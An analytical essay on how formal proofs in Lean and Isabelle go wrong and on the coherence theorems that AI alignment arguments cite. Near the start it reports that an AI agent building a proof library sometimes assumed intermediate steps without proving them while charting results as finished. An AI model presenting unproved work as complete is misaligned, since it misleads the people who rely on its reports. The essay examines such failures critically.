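A theorem can also assume what it is meant to prove. For example, it might state that truthful bidding is weakly dominant in a certain auction, but include the hypothesis that no bidder can gain by bidding anything other than their value. The proof is then one line and would be the same for every auction.

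A theorem that assumes its own conclusion is harder to spot in a long file. The definition of "auction" might include truthfulness, so that a theorem stating that auctions are truthful would need no extra hypothesis. Or the theorem might assume an intermediate step that contains all the difficulty of the proof.

Garg reports that the AI agent writing the Lean for EconCSLib, his library of formalized papers, sometimes assumed an intermediate step instead of deriving it from the paper's own assumptions. The agent also charts each paper's results, with finished ones in green, and Garg repeatedly had to ask whether the green results depended on anything unproved. A paper in the library now counts as only partially formalized if one of its results still needs an outside assumption, which makes it harder to mistake that assumption for part of a finished proof. Two auction and fair-division papers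 have this label because their formalizations assume standard results about computational complexity without proving them.

Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, but the list would not reveal this error. A hypothesis is part of the theorem's statement, so Lean does not count it as an axiom.

### Definitions that differ from the usual ones

In Lean, a number divided by zero is zero. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 4 − 5 = 0. A function in Lean has to return some value for every input, and these conventions spare users from showing at every step that a denominator isn't zero. But a user who overlooks them can write a definition that doesn't mean what they intended. Suppose someone counts votes with natural numbers and defines a candidate's margin as votes for minus votes against. If a beats b by 5 votes to 4, a's margin is 1 and b's is 0, as if b had tied. Lean would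 then accept a proof that no candidate ever has a negative margin.

Garg gives an example from the paper on rating systems, which has a theorem that a rating's squared bias is a convex function of the product's quality. The Lean version uses `JensenConvex`, which is defined in the shared library, not in the compact file that reviewers read.

He also prints the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a method that draws a random guess at the value of each option from one's current beliefs and picks the option with the highest guess. Garg writes that he can't readily tell whether the definition is right. It is narrower than the usual one in two ways:

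- It represents beliefs with a Lean type called `PMF`, which can spread probability over a list of values but not over a continuous range. Textbook examples usually have continuous beliefs, such as a beta distribution for an unknown probability.
- It breaks ties by a fixed rule. If two options are certain to be equally good, the definition doesn't allow a coin toss between them.

The theorems the library lists as checked for this paper are about the bias, variance and error of ratings, so they probably don't depend on this definition. But a later proof that reused the definition would cover fewer cases than its wording suggests.

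### Who checks the statements in EconCSLib

Garg finds errors most often in the translation into Lean, but language models do most of the checking of that step. They check whether every statement in the paper has a Lean counterpart, whether each counterpart is accurate, and whether the statements fit together. Garg added the last check because terms had changed meaning between statements in early attempts.

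To judge accuracy, the library uses back-translation:

1. A model that has not seen the paper translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical notation.
2. Another model, also without context, compares the result with the printed statement and decides whether they are equivalent. If it is uncertain, it flags the statement for a person.

It makes sense not to show the first model the paper, because a model that knew what the statement was supposed to say might write that instead of what the Lean code says. But names in the code can still reveal the intended meaning. A model may well translate `JensenConvex` as "convex" without checking the definition. The library's report on one auction paper recommends writing formulas out in full before the models review them, so that they don't have to rely on names.

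A larger problem is that the same agent, OpenAI's Codex, both writes the Lean and judges it. If it misreads an ambiguous sentence when translating the paper, it may misread the sentence in the same way when checking the translation. Garg, who has also co-written a paper on correlated errors in language models, acknowledges this. Suppose that 1 statement in 20 is mistranslated. A judge that misses a tenth of these errors leaves 1 bad statement in 200. If the judge misses half of them because it tends to make the same mistakes as the writer, it leaves 1 in 40.

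The library's 24 papers contain 865 definitions and theorem statements for people to review. By 2 July 2026, people had reviewed only 10, all from the 27 in the rating-systems paper. They found no mismatches but marked two statements as uncertain because they did not know whether to trust shared definitions such as `JensenConvex`. For the other 23 papers, "formalized" means that Lean accepted the proofs and a language model approved the statements.

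Garg acknowledges this and calls human review the main bottleneck. Most of the researchers he wants to reach don't know enough Lean to do this review. He thinks review by language models may not be enough when the stakes are high, and leaves open whether it is enough for conference submissions.

In the other library called EconCSLib, by Bei and colleagues, an expert in Lean writes the main definitions and statements, and a language model helps with the proofs. The shared library includes only statements that an expert has approved, so it may avoid the problem with "convex", but it grows only as fast as people who know both Lean and economics can work. Garg's library grows faster, but nobody has reviewed most of its supporting code, which he calls a form of "AI Slop". He has told his agent to use definitions from expert-reviewed libraries where they exist, and he hopes to use those of Bei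 and colleagues.

Experts can also get definitions wrong. Wiedijk, who knew Mizar well, misread two of Arrow's conditions before he arrived at a correct statement. He noticed the mistakes himself, but such mistakes are less likely to be noticed if nobody reads the definitions.

### Unproved placeholders

Lean and Isabelle have a command called `sorry` that stands in for a missing proof. It lets users work on the rest of a file and come back to the proof later. A theorem that depends on a forgotten `sorry` has no complete proof.

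A `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, is usually easy to catch. Lean prints a warning, and the placeholder appears in its list of the axioms used. Garg's scripts also search the files for the word. Isabelle accepts `sorry` while someone is editing, but normally rejects it when building a finished project.

This safeguard failed in December 2025. *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* (Makarius, 2026) reports that Isabelle2025-1 treated commands in a build as if a user were typing them, because of a confusion between two options, so builds accepted `sorry`. A corrected release followed in January. An honest user could easily have run into this bug by forgetting a placeholder and trusting the build to find it. The missing proofs are easy to find by searching the files for `sorry` or rebuilding them with the corrected version.

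### Bugs in the checker

A bug in the kernel is potentially much worse, because it can make a proof assistant accept a proof of a contradiction, and therefore of anything. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published an example for Isabelle:

1. Declare a constant c that is either true or false, without saying which.
2. Define a type T whose members are "true" and c.
3. Define c as the statement that T has more than one member.

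A user could declare a constant c, build a type T from it, and only then define c as true exactly when T has two members. If c is true, T has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true. Isabelle rejected definitions that referred directly to themselves, but it did not detect a circle that went through a type. An honest user was unlikely to meet this bug, because most definitions introduce a constant and define it in one step.

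Lean had two kernel bugs in July 2026. Both required a "malicious" metaprogram, a proof-building program written to exploit a flaw in the kernel, so honest users were again unlikely to run into them. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release note from the non-profit that develops Lean, reports that Patrick Hulin found one of the bugs with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

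The other bug let Lean's kernel accept a proof of a contradiction. It was discovered through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance and without using `sorry`. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

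Independent kernels are the main defence. Lean FRO (2026) lists several, including nanoda, written in Rust, and runs a site where anyone can submit another. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That is a good argument about proofs that trigger a bug by accident, but Kumar's proof got past nanoda too. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda did not have the same bug, but the proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda.

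Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, discusses the case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog, Machine Logic. He says he does not want to gloat, because Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had such bugs too. In a 2016 message that Ken Kubota quotes, Isabelle's developer Makarius Wenzel similarly wrote that no prover of this kind had ever been "100% correct" and that anyone whose work depended on such correctness should reconsider.

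None of this gives much reason to doubt the formalizations of Arrow's or Vickrey's theorem. People wrote those proofs to understand the argument, and several systems have accepted them. More caution is sensible when a language model has written a hundred thousand lines that nobody has read. A model that tries many ways to get a proof accepted might come across a kernel bug that someone writing an honest proof would not. Judging by Garg's evidence, though, wrong statements are still far more common than kernel bugs.

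### Ways to catch these errors

A formalizer can test a definition on an example with a known answer. A 5–4 election exposes the faulty definition of margin, because b's margin should be −1 but comes out as 0. It also helps to try examples that should not meet the definition. If the formalizer has swapped the phrases in the definition of a dictatorial rule, plurality voting will meet the definition when it should not.

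To rule out contradictory hypotheses, a formalizer can prove in Lean that some example satisfies them. For Gibbard–Satterthwaite, the example can be a dictatorship, which is strategyproof and lets every alternative win. The example should be typical. Someone who is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies Li's printed axioms, so the formalizer would notice the problem only by trying a more typical person, such as someone who prefers $2 to $1. Impossibility theorems need a different test because their conditions are meant to conflict. The formalizer can drop one condition at a time and show that some rule meets the rest. If no rule does, the conflict may come from a mistake in one of the remaining definitions.

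These tests do not detect a conclusion that has been included among the hypotheses. A hypothesis that the auction is truthful would pass, for example, because many auctions are truthful. To find this error, someone has to read each hypothesis and check whether the paper assumes it.

As another safeguard, two people can formalize the printed statement separately and then try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. Nipkow's and Wiedijk's versions of independence would have failed this test for rankings with ties, and the failed proof would have shown exactly how they differ. The test doesn't help if both people misread the paper in the same way.

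*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that consults the paper's author, in ordinary mathematical language, when a sentence has several plausible readings and the context doesn't settle which is meant. When the context does settle it, the system records its chosen reading, which the author can change. For one paper with seven results, it recorded 94 such readings. Four more questions came up only while it was writing the Lean statements, including whether a certain constant could depend on the sample size. One company's model writes most of the Lean and another company's does the final review, which should reduce shared mistakes, although the system uses a single model if the other isn't available. The system is meant for authors checking their own papers, so it is less useful for classic papers whose authors can no longer answer questions.

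### Consistent axioms can be false

Even if a formalization passes all these tests, its axioms may not be true of the world. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) starts from Ludwig von Mises' view that the laws of economics follow from the fact that people act with a purpose. It states his assumptions as axioms and derives several of his conclusions, including the law of diminishing marginal utility, that each additional unit of a good serves a less urgent end. Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues found that this law needs five premises that the usual verbal argument leaves unstated.

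They also check whether the basic axioms contradict each other. In Lean, they construct a model of Robinson Crusoe, who goes on acting forever, and prove that he satisfies all the axioms. The axioms are therefore consistent if Lean's own logic is.

Showing that the axioms are consistent doesn't show that real people satisfy them. One axiom says that at each moment a person strictly ranks all the ends they might pursue, with no ties. A traveller who is indifferent between the sea and the mountains violates it. Axioms that allow ties are also consistent, and at most one of the two sets can describe her. The paper compares its approach to Hilbert's axioms for Euclid's geometry. Euclidean and hyperbolic geometry are both consistent if either is, but they disagree about whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180°, and only measurement can settle which is true of physical space.

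Komendarczyk and colleagues write that their work "verifies, rather than tests" Mises' propositions, and that a statistical study must be flawed if it finds no unemployment among workers whose productivity falls below the minimum wage. Mises thought his starting point was certain because denying that people act is itself an act. That may be a good reason to believe that people act with a purpose, but it doesn't support the claim that they are never indifferent. The formalization also doesn't support the claim about minimum wages, because it does not yet cover production, exchange or money.

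## How often published results need repair

The defects described so far are ones that somebody noticed, so they don't show how common defects are. An estimate requires a set of checked papers that includes those found to have no defects, and a count of how many needed a change. A few such sets exist, but they differ in how people chose the papers and what they counted as a defect, and none is a random sample of economics or decision theory.

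### Three changes in twenty papers

Garg's library is the closest thing to a sample of economics papers. It had 20 fully formalized papers as of 2 July 2026. Garg co-wrote 14 of them, and the other six are prominent papers by other people, such as Gale and Shapley's 1962 article on stable marriage. The count below leaves out the library's four partly formalized papers.

Garg says he has found no "fatal" mistakes, but he did find small bugs, unstated assumptions and wrong proofs of true theorems. His table lists a change to a printed statement for three of the 20 papers (15%): a recommender-system bound was missing a factor of 2, a rating-system claim needs a quality strictly between 0 and 1, and an auction-revenue bound takes its wording from the later journal version.

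With so few papers, chance alone could move this figure a lot. A Wilson interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit a count reasonably well, assuming that the papers are random draws from some larger collection. For a proportion p of n papers, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here p is 0.15 and n is 20:

1. p + z²/2n = 0.15 + 0.096 = 0.246.
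2. z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) = 1.96 × √(0.006375 + 0.0024) = 0.184.
3. 1 + z²/n = 1.192.
4. The limits are (0.246 − 0.184)/1.192 = 0.05 and (0.246 + 0.184)/1.192 = 0.36.

The interval therefore runs from about 5% to 36%. The more familiar formula, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), would put the lower limit slightly below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

The figure also depends on whether we count papers or statements. The 20 papers contain 704 definitions and theorem statements for people to review, and 3 out of 704 is less than half a percent. A journal editor might care about the rate per paper, but the rate per statement is more relevant to someone who wants to cite a single theorem.

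For these 20 papers, 15% is a minimum, provided that the three changes are right. Garg's table mostly leaves out problems with proofs. He says that the AI agent had to find new proofs for some true theorems, but not how many. In a 2025 paper on demographic prediction, one step in the proof of the first theorem was too vague for the agent to follow, so the Lean version uses a different proof of the same bound. The table omits this because the theorem didn't change. Other changes may have gone unnoticed. People have reviewed very few of the Lean statements, and a paper counts as unchanged if its Lean version adds a condition that nobody has noticed.

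The 15% is not a good estimate for economics as a whole. Garg chose papers that were already famous or that he knew well because he had helped write them. His public list also favours successes, because unfinished papers stay by default in a private repository, which held three in July. If all three needed a changed statement, the rate would rise to 6 out of 23, or 26%. However, Lean revealed the need for at most two of the three changes already counted, since the bound in the auction paper had already been revised by 2006.

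### What formalizers say

Eberl's experience suggests that much more than 15% of proofs have some defect. In an email to Paulson and colleagues, he wrote that formalizing any non-trivial pen-and-paper proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases, and called this "at most a slight exaggeration". This is compatible with Garg's figure, which includes only changed statements, because Eberl counts anything wrong with a proof. Most of the mistakes he finds are easy to fix, and some people tell him that they are not really mistakes.

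Even a short proof can have a gap. Rodriguez Caballero found one when he tried to formalize a one-page article from 2001 about Pythagorean triples, and he then started the exchange by asking for examples to cite.

Few of these discoveries reach print, so published corrections are a poor guide to how many defects formalizers find. Even when a mistake is not so trivial, Eberl estimates a roughly 50% chance that the authors will answer a polite email. Garg is unsure whether to send journals an erratum, post a note online or write to the authors, and he worries that the community could end up "drowning in errata".

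### Fifty theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*

A larger sample comes from pure mathematics. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers by hand, formalizing the statements but not the proofs. The *Annals*, a top pure mathematics journal, published 207 papers between 2020 and mid-2026. The team mostly started with the theorems that were easiest to state in Lean. People reviewed each statement, and language models then audited it.

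Nine of the 50 papers, or 18%, had a slip in the printed statement or a definition behind it. The Wilson interval is about 10% to 31%. Human reviewers found two of the nine. The language models found the other seven, all with missing assumptions that made a theorem false. Many of the slips resemble the boundary cases in auction theory:

- Manjul Bhargava's theorem about random polynomials is false for polynomials of degree 2.
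- A theorem by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao needs a certain set to be non-empty.
- An inequality by Guth and Maynard may fail when one of its parameters is exactly 1.
- Alexander Smith's paper defines a constant as the least number with a certain property, but it should be the greatest.

Browning and colleagues call essentially all of these slips trivial. They posted the corrected statements as a public challenge, and by 2 October 2026 outside teams had submitted machine-checked proofs of 40 of the 50. At least 40 of the theorems are therefore true as corrected. The other ten may well be true too. They had no accepted proof by then, either because the proofs are hard to formalize or because no team had got to them. The Lean proofs don't show that the published proofs are correct, because they may use different arguments.

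The language models also found mistakes in 11 of the team's own Lean statements, more than the number of papers with slips. Mathematicians with experience of Lean had carefully reviewed these statements and missed the mistakes. FormalConjectures, a larger collection of mostly open problems, had 3,604 formal statements by the same date and had needed 511 fixes for faulty translations. A low count of errors in Garg's papers is hard to trust when people have reviewed so few of the translations.

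### Three papers checked by the people who wrote them

The highest rates come from *PaperFormalizer*, whose developers tried the system on three of their own papers.

| Subject of the paper | Results | Results that needed revision |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment effects in extreme events | 7 | 5 |
| Neural causal models | 29 | 15 |
| Optimal transport | 12 | 0 |

In total, 20 of the 48 results (42%) needed revision. But results in the same paper depend on one another, so this is much weaker evidence than 48 independent tests would be. In the first paper, the errors go back to one proposition and one lemma. Three other results rely on the proposition and inherit its error, though their proofs also contain separate errors. The remaining two had no errors of their own, but the developers had to restate them to match the revised results.

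The errors in the first paper are more serious than forgotten boundary cases, because the system reports a result as wrong only if it finds a counterexample that readers would not dismiss as degenerate. Otherwise, it adds a condition to the result.

The faulty proposition gives a formula for the average effect of a treatment when a random shock is extreme. In the counterexample, a coin toss decides who gets the treatment. When the shock is large, the treatment produces an outcome as large as the shock in people who get it, but would produce only a small one in those who don't. Over shocks of all sizes, the treatment would produce the same distribution of outcomes in both groups, as the paper assumes. But the data show treated outcomes only for people who received the treatment, so the formula gives an effect of 1.5 when the true average is 0.75. The repair keeps the formula and adds conditions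 that exclude such cases.

Another mistake concerns how quickly an estimate improves as the number of observations, n, grows. The published bound on the estimation error shrinks like n^(−1/5), but in the counterexample the error shrinks only like n^(−2/15). With a million observations, and ignoring constants, these rates give about 0.06 and 0.16. In the paper on neural causal models, two results were false and no repair could preserve their claims, though neither was a main result.

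Three papers by overlapping authors can't show what is typical, especially since one needed no changes. The developers were also demonstrating a tool for finding errors, which may have affected which papers they presented. Still, the results suggest that long statistical proofs may contain more serious errors than short proofs of famous theorems.

### Papers checked by human readers

The best-known figure for mathematics comes from reviews of published papers, not from formalization. The algebraist George Bergman wrote 84 reviews for *Mathematical Reviews* and, unlike most reviewers, read the papers carefully. Lamport (2022) went through these reviews in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* and judged that 28 of them, a third, reported a serious error. Only 11, or 13%, reported an incorrect result. Some of those results were wrong because they relied on other papers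 in which Bergman had found errors.

For years, Lamport said in talks that about a third of published mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) apologized and wrote that he should have said "incorrect proofs or theorems".

The figures rest on one reader's work in one field, ring theory, and on Lamport's judgment of which errors were serious. Lamport takes some reassurance from having classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and counted 17 errors each time. But the agreement is less impressive than it looks, because he could not decide about one review the second time and classified it as error-free so that the totals would match.

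Lamport found only one other publication with relevant data, a 2013 study by Joseph Grcar. It measured how often journals publish errata and corrigenda, and Grcar says that few errors are reported that way. An interview in Retraction Watch's *Retractions aren't enough* (2016) shows how luck can affect such a figure. A researcher put his own correction rate at about 0.5%, based on two articles he had corrected. He learned that one of them contained a false theorem because someone mailed him a counterexample several years later, and without that letter his rate would have been half as high.

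Much higher figures also circulate with little support. A reader's comment on the Shape of Code blog post *What is the error rate for published mathematical proofs* (2013) repeats a claim that about half of published proofs are defective. The comment cites a 1990 article, which attributes the claim to an unnamed former editor of *Mathematical Reviews*.

With language models, researchers can now check far more papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses these models to count errors in published AI papers, not only those with theorems. However, a model may report an error where there is none or miss a real one. Garg points out that a model's failure to find an error is not enough evidence that a proof is correct.

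### Defects and changed conclusions

Defects in proofs, false printed statements and losses of a paper's main conclusion occur at different rates, so the table lists them separately.

| Source | Papers | Some defect | Changed or incorrect statement | Main conclusion lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg | 20 | At least 4 | 3 (15%) | None |
| Browning and colleagues | 50 | At least 9, with proofs unchecked | 9 (18%) | None known |
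| *PaperFormalizer* | 3 | 2 | 2 | None, but some results are weaker |
| Lamport | 84 | 28, serious errors only | 11 (13%) | Not recorded |

The three larger sets have similar rates of changed or incorrect statements, partly by coincidence. Lamport left out easily corrected mistakes, so he would probably have ignored most of the slips in the *Annals* papers. Bergman's 13% therefore suggests a higher rate of serious errors than the 18% in the *Annals* does.

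The number of defective proofs also depends on the standard of proof. *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks and ability to defend*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, suggests that the most common kind of error may be a flawed proof of a true theorem, and that many examples reflect changing standards. David Hilbert found previously unnoticed gaps in Euclid's proofs, but the theorems were still true. Proof assistants apply a stricter standard than referees, so some of what Eberl finds would not have counted as a defect when the papers were published.

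### Biases in both directions

Rates from formalization understate how often published results need repair. Formalizers tend to choose theorems that many people have already reread, and proofs that look tidy. Nipkow, for example, first picked the proof of Arrow's theorem that looked shortest. Archives of finished work lower the rates further. *Lean Pool* (Ilin 2026) describes a collection of 211 projects that accepts only complete formalizations of known results, so it excludes any project abandoned because the theorem turned out to be false.

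Rereading is not always enough, however. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists errors in published proofs, including a theorem that Jan-Erik Roos published in 1961 and many people used before Amnon Neeman gave a counterexample in 2002. It also includes Vladimir Voevodsky's explanation for such cases, that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. The false claim about the quantum Prisoner's Dilemma likewise went uncorrected for 20 years.

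Other biases make errors look more common than they are, because dramatic cases attract attention. Chow (2014), in *formal proofs /query*, asked whether formalization had ever revealed a major error in an accepted proof that nobody could fix, leaving the problem open again for a long time. He thought mathematicians would probably have heard of such a case. In a later message, to which Paulson replied in 2020, Chow pointed to two convincing examples of less extreme but still significant errors, taken from a thread on the website MathOverflow about proofs that turned out to be wrong after formalization. The thread doesn't count the proofs that passed, so it can't be used to estimate how often formalization finds errors.

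Bernstein's list has the same limitation. One entry reports that in October 2026 Axiom Math published counterexamples to more than 30 claims about the classification of finite simple groups. These may be a small share of the claims in that literature, since the proof of the classification alone runs to more than ten thousand pages. Another entry gives a rough total. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez reported an error in a 2023 paper and mentioned errors in four others out of "a few dozen".

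A better estimate for economics would need a random sample of journal articles. If 15 out of 100 needed a changed statement, the Wilson interval would narrow to about 9% to 23%. Garg estimates that his first 13 papers, with about five more in progress, used around $16,000 worth of language-model tokens at list prices, so a sample of 100 might cost roughly $100,000. If the sampled papers were like those in his library, people would also have to compare about 3,600 formal statements with the printed ones. Without that comparison, translation errors could make the count too high or too low.

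## The theorems that AI alignment arguments cite

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. Much of the theory concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers often argue from theorems. Such an argument can fail because the theorem's proof is flawed, or because the theorem is true but real AI systems don't meet its assumptions.

### Theorems borrowed from economics and probability

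Developers often train language models on ratings from many people, who disagree. Abhilash Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) uses impossibility theorems from voting theory to argue that no single voting rule can settle such disagreements while respecting democratic norms. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) also considers people who misreport what they want, the subject of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) draws on Harsanyi's theorem, and Aran Nayebi's 2025 work on how hard it is for humans and machines to reach agreement builds on Aumann's.

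Some AI alignment arguments cite theorems about rational choice to predict how capable AI systems will behave. Thornley (2023) collects many examples in *There are no coherence theorems*. Steve Omohundro's 2007 paper on self-improving AI claims to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from the assumption that an agent has no vulnerabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* mentions Cox's theorem, and a review of the essay also mentions Savage's.

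| Theorem | What the alignment text takes from it | Formalized? | Repair | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | Mishra: no voting rule is fair in every respect | Yes | Add missing cases to proofs | None, since the theorem is unchanged and the raters are finite in number |
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite | Conitzer and colleagues: people may gain by misreporting | Yes | Prove a skipped step and fix small slips | None, since the theorem is unchanged |
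| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Omohundro: capable agents maximize expected utility | Yes | State the independence axiom openly | None for modern versions, but the argument must also defend completeness |
| Savage | Review of Yudkowsky: probabilities also follow from preferences | Apparently not | Accept bounded utility or restrict the acts | Some, since an agent that values each extra paperclip equally, without limit, violates the axioms |
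| Harsanyi | Russell: a machine serving many people should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities | Apparently not | Use a different proof, and a stronger condition to get positive weights | Some, since without that condition a person's weight could be negative |
| Aumann | Nayebi: humans and machines can reach agreement by exchanging information | Yes | Assume common knowledge of which prior people share | None for Nayebi, who drops the common prior, but serious for anyone who claims that rational agents can't disagree |
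| Cox | Yudkowsky: coherent beliefs are probabilities | Apparently not | Add a density assumption | Some, since the repaired theorem excludes an agent that considers only finitely many propositions |

Alignment researchers have also proved their own results. The formalizations described so far don't cover the results below, and the slips noted there were found by reading the proofs by hand.

### Coherence arguments

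In an example from Omohundro, repeated in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, someone prefers being in San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. If she pays $20 for each taxi, three rides bring her back to where she started with $60 less. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits her preferences, because San Jose would need a higher utility than itself.

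Coherence arguments generalize from such cases. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument then goes:

1. By various theorems, an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
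3. Therefore, such systems can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

Authors usually add that systems of this kind will tend to acquire resources and resist being shut down.

Thornley objects that no theorem establishes step 1. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems start from axioms about preferences and don't refer to dominated strategies. Cox's theorem is about beliefs, as are Dutch book arguments, which show that someone whose beliefs violate the laws of probability can be led to accept bets that lose money for certain. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. It states that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

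Omohundro's derivation has the same gap. According to Thornley, Omohundro treated preferences without cycles as a complete ranking. The taxi example rules out cycles, but an agent can avoid cycles without comparing every pair of options.

A commenter on the post gave a small theorem that does start from money pumps. Let A(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation x to situation y, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent. Suppose no round trip has a positive total price. Then if the agent would pay to go from x to y and from y to z, someone would have to pay it to go from z back to x, since otherwise the three moves would be a money pump. The proof is correct, but the theorem assumes completeness without listing it as a condition, because A is defined for every pair of situations. The commenter points this out himself and argues that no summary in English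 can list every condition of a theorem. That is a fair defence for omitting a condition that readers would grant, but completeness is the condition in dispute.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker conclusion, that AI systems face some pressure to become more goal-directed. This conclusion is about how AI systems develop, so a counterexample to step 1 doesn't refute it.

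### An agent that avoids the money pump

Suppose Ann can't compare a Fabergé egg with her long-lost wedding album. She prefers neither, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't change this. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent, she would prefer whichever option came with an extra dollar. No utility function can represent Ann's preferences if it assigns equal utility to any two options when she prefers neither. The egg and the egg plus a dollar would both have the same utility as the album, yet she prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

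Ann has the egg, and a dealer tells her in advance that he will make two offers:

1. She can swap the egg for the album.
2. If she does, she can then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar.

Neither swap goes against her preferences, but accepting both is a dominated strategy because it leaves her with the egg and a dollar less than she started with.

Ann doesn't have to accept both trades, however. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Once Ann has given up the egg, this policy rules out the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album. She has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so the policy never makes her act against her preferences.

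Thornley proves that this holds more generally if strict preferences are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down x to reach a choice between y and z, and the policy rules out y because y is worse than x. The policy would force a bad choice only if z were worse than y. But then z would also be worse than x, and an agent that could see this coming would have taken x.

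The policy doesn't deal with a sweetened offer, in which the dealer would swap the album for the egg *plus* a dollar. If Ann keeps the egg at the start, she misses a dollar she could have had, but she hasn't chosen anything worse than an option she turned down earlier.

### A contract that completes preferences

John Wentworth once thought that preferences with gaps need not lead to dominated strategies. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that they do, because an agent would do better by committing in advance to fill the gaps. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John values anchovy at 1, mushroom at 2 and pepperoni at 3, while David values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't compare anchovy with either.

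Suppose that on 20 evenings out of 100 John and David have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy, and on the other 80 they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. John vetoes every swap to anchovy, and David vetoes every swap to pepperoni. They could instead sign a contract in which John gives up his veto and David gives up his with some probability. The totals below are averages.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total | David's total |
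|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 20 | 80 | 0 | 120 | 260 |
| David always gives way | 0 | 20 | 80 | 260 | 220 |
| David gives way with probability ¼ | 0 | 80 | 20 | 140 | 280 |

David would refuse a contract under which he always gives way. If he gives way with a probability of one quarter, they have anchovy as often as before and pepperoni replaces mushroom on 20 evenings, so both gain. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them until its preferences fit a utility function.

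Their informal argument assumes, without stating it, that strict preference is transitive. They claim that preferences without cycles fit a utility function unless the system prefers one option to another and can't compare either with some third option. For example, a system might prefer a to b and b to c, but have no preference between a and c. It has no cycle, and only one pair lacks a preference, so their claim implies that a utility function fits. But that function would have to give a and c the same value while also putting a above b and b above c, which is impossible. The omission doesn't affect the pizza example, because John and David each have a utility function, which makes their shared preferences transitive.

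In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects to the veto rule, not to the proof. John and David consider one swap at a time, but an agent that looks ahead can follow what Thornley calls the Caprice Rule. Such an agent may have several utility functions, like John's and David's. It rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence scores higher on at least one of these functions and no lower on the others, and it may choose any sequence that remains. In the sweetened version of the dealer's offer, the rule forbids Ann to keep the plain egg, because she could have the egg plus a dollar. She may choose either that or the album.

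Wentworth replied that agents seldom know which trades they will be able to make. Thornley answered by treating an uncertain future trade as part of a lottery. Ann would then compare the egg with a lottery that gives her, say, the egg plus a dollar if the sweetened offer comes and the album if it doesn't.

This led to a disagreement about what "dominated" means. Another commenter argued that keeping the egg is dominated, since the lottery gives Ann something better if the offer comes and something she can't compare with the egg if it doesn't. Thornley showed that defining dominance this way produces cycles. In the table, a coin toss decides what each option gives.

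| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Album | Album |
| 2 | Album − $1 | Egg + $1 |
| 3 | Egg | Egg |
| 4 | Egg − $1 | Album + $1 |

Option 1 gives Ann something better than option 2 on heads and something incomparable on tails, so by the commenter's definition option 1 dominates option 2. In the same way, option 2 dominates 3, 3 dominates 4, and 4 dominates 1. An agent that always preferred the dominating option would have circular preferences, which coherence arguments are meant to rule out.

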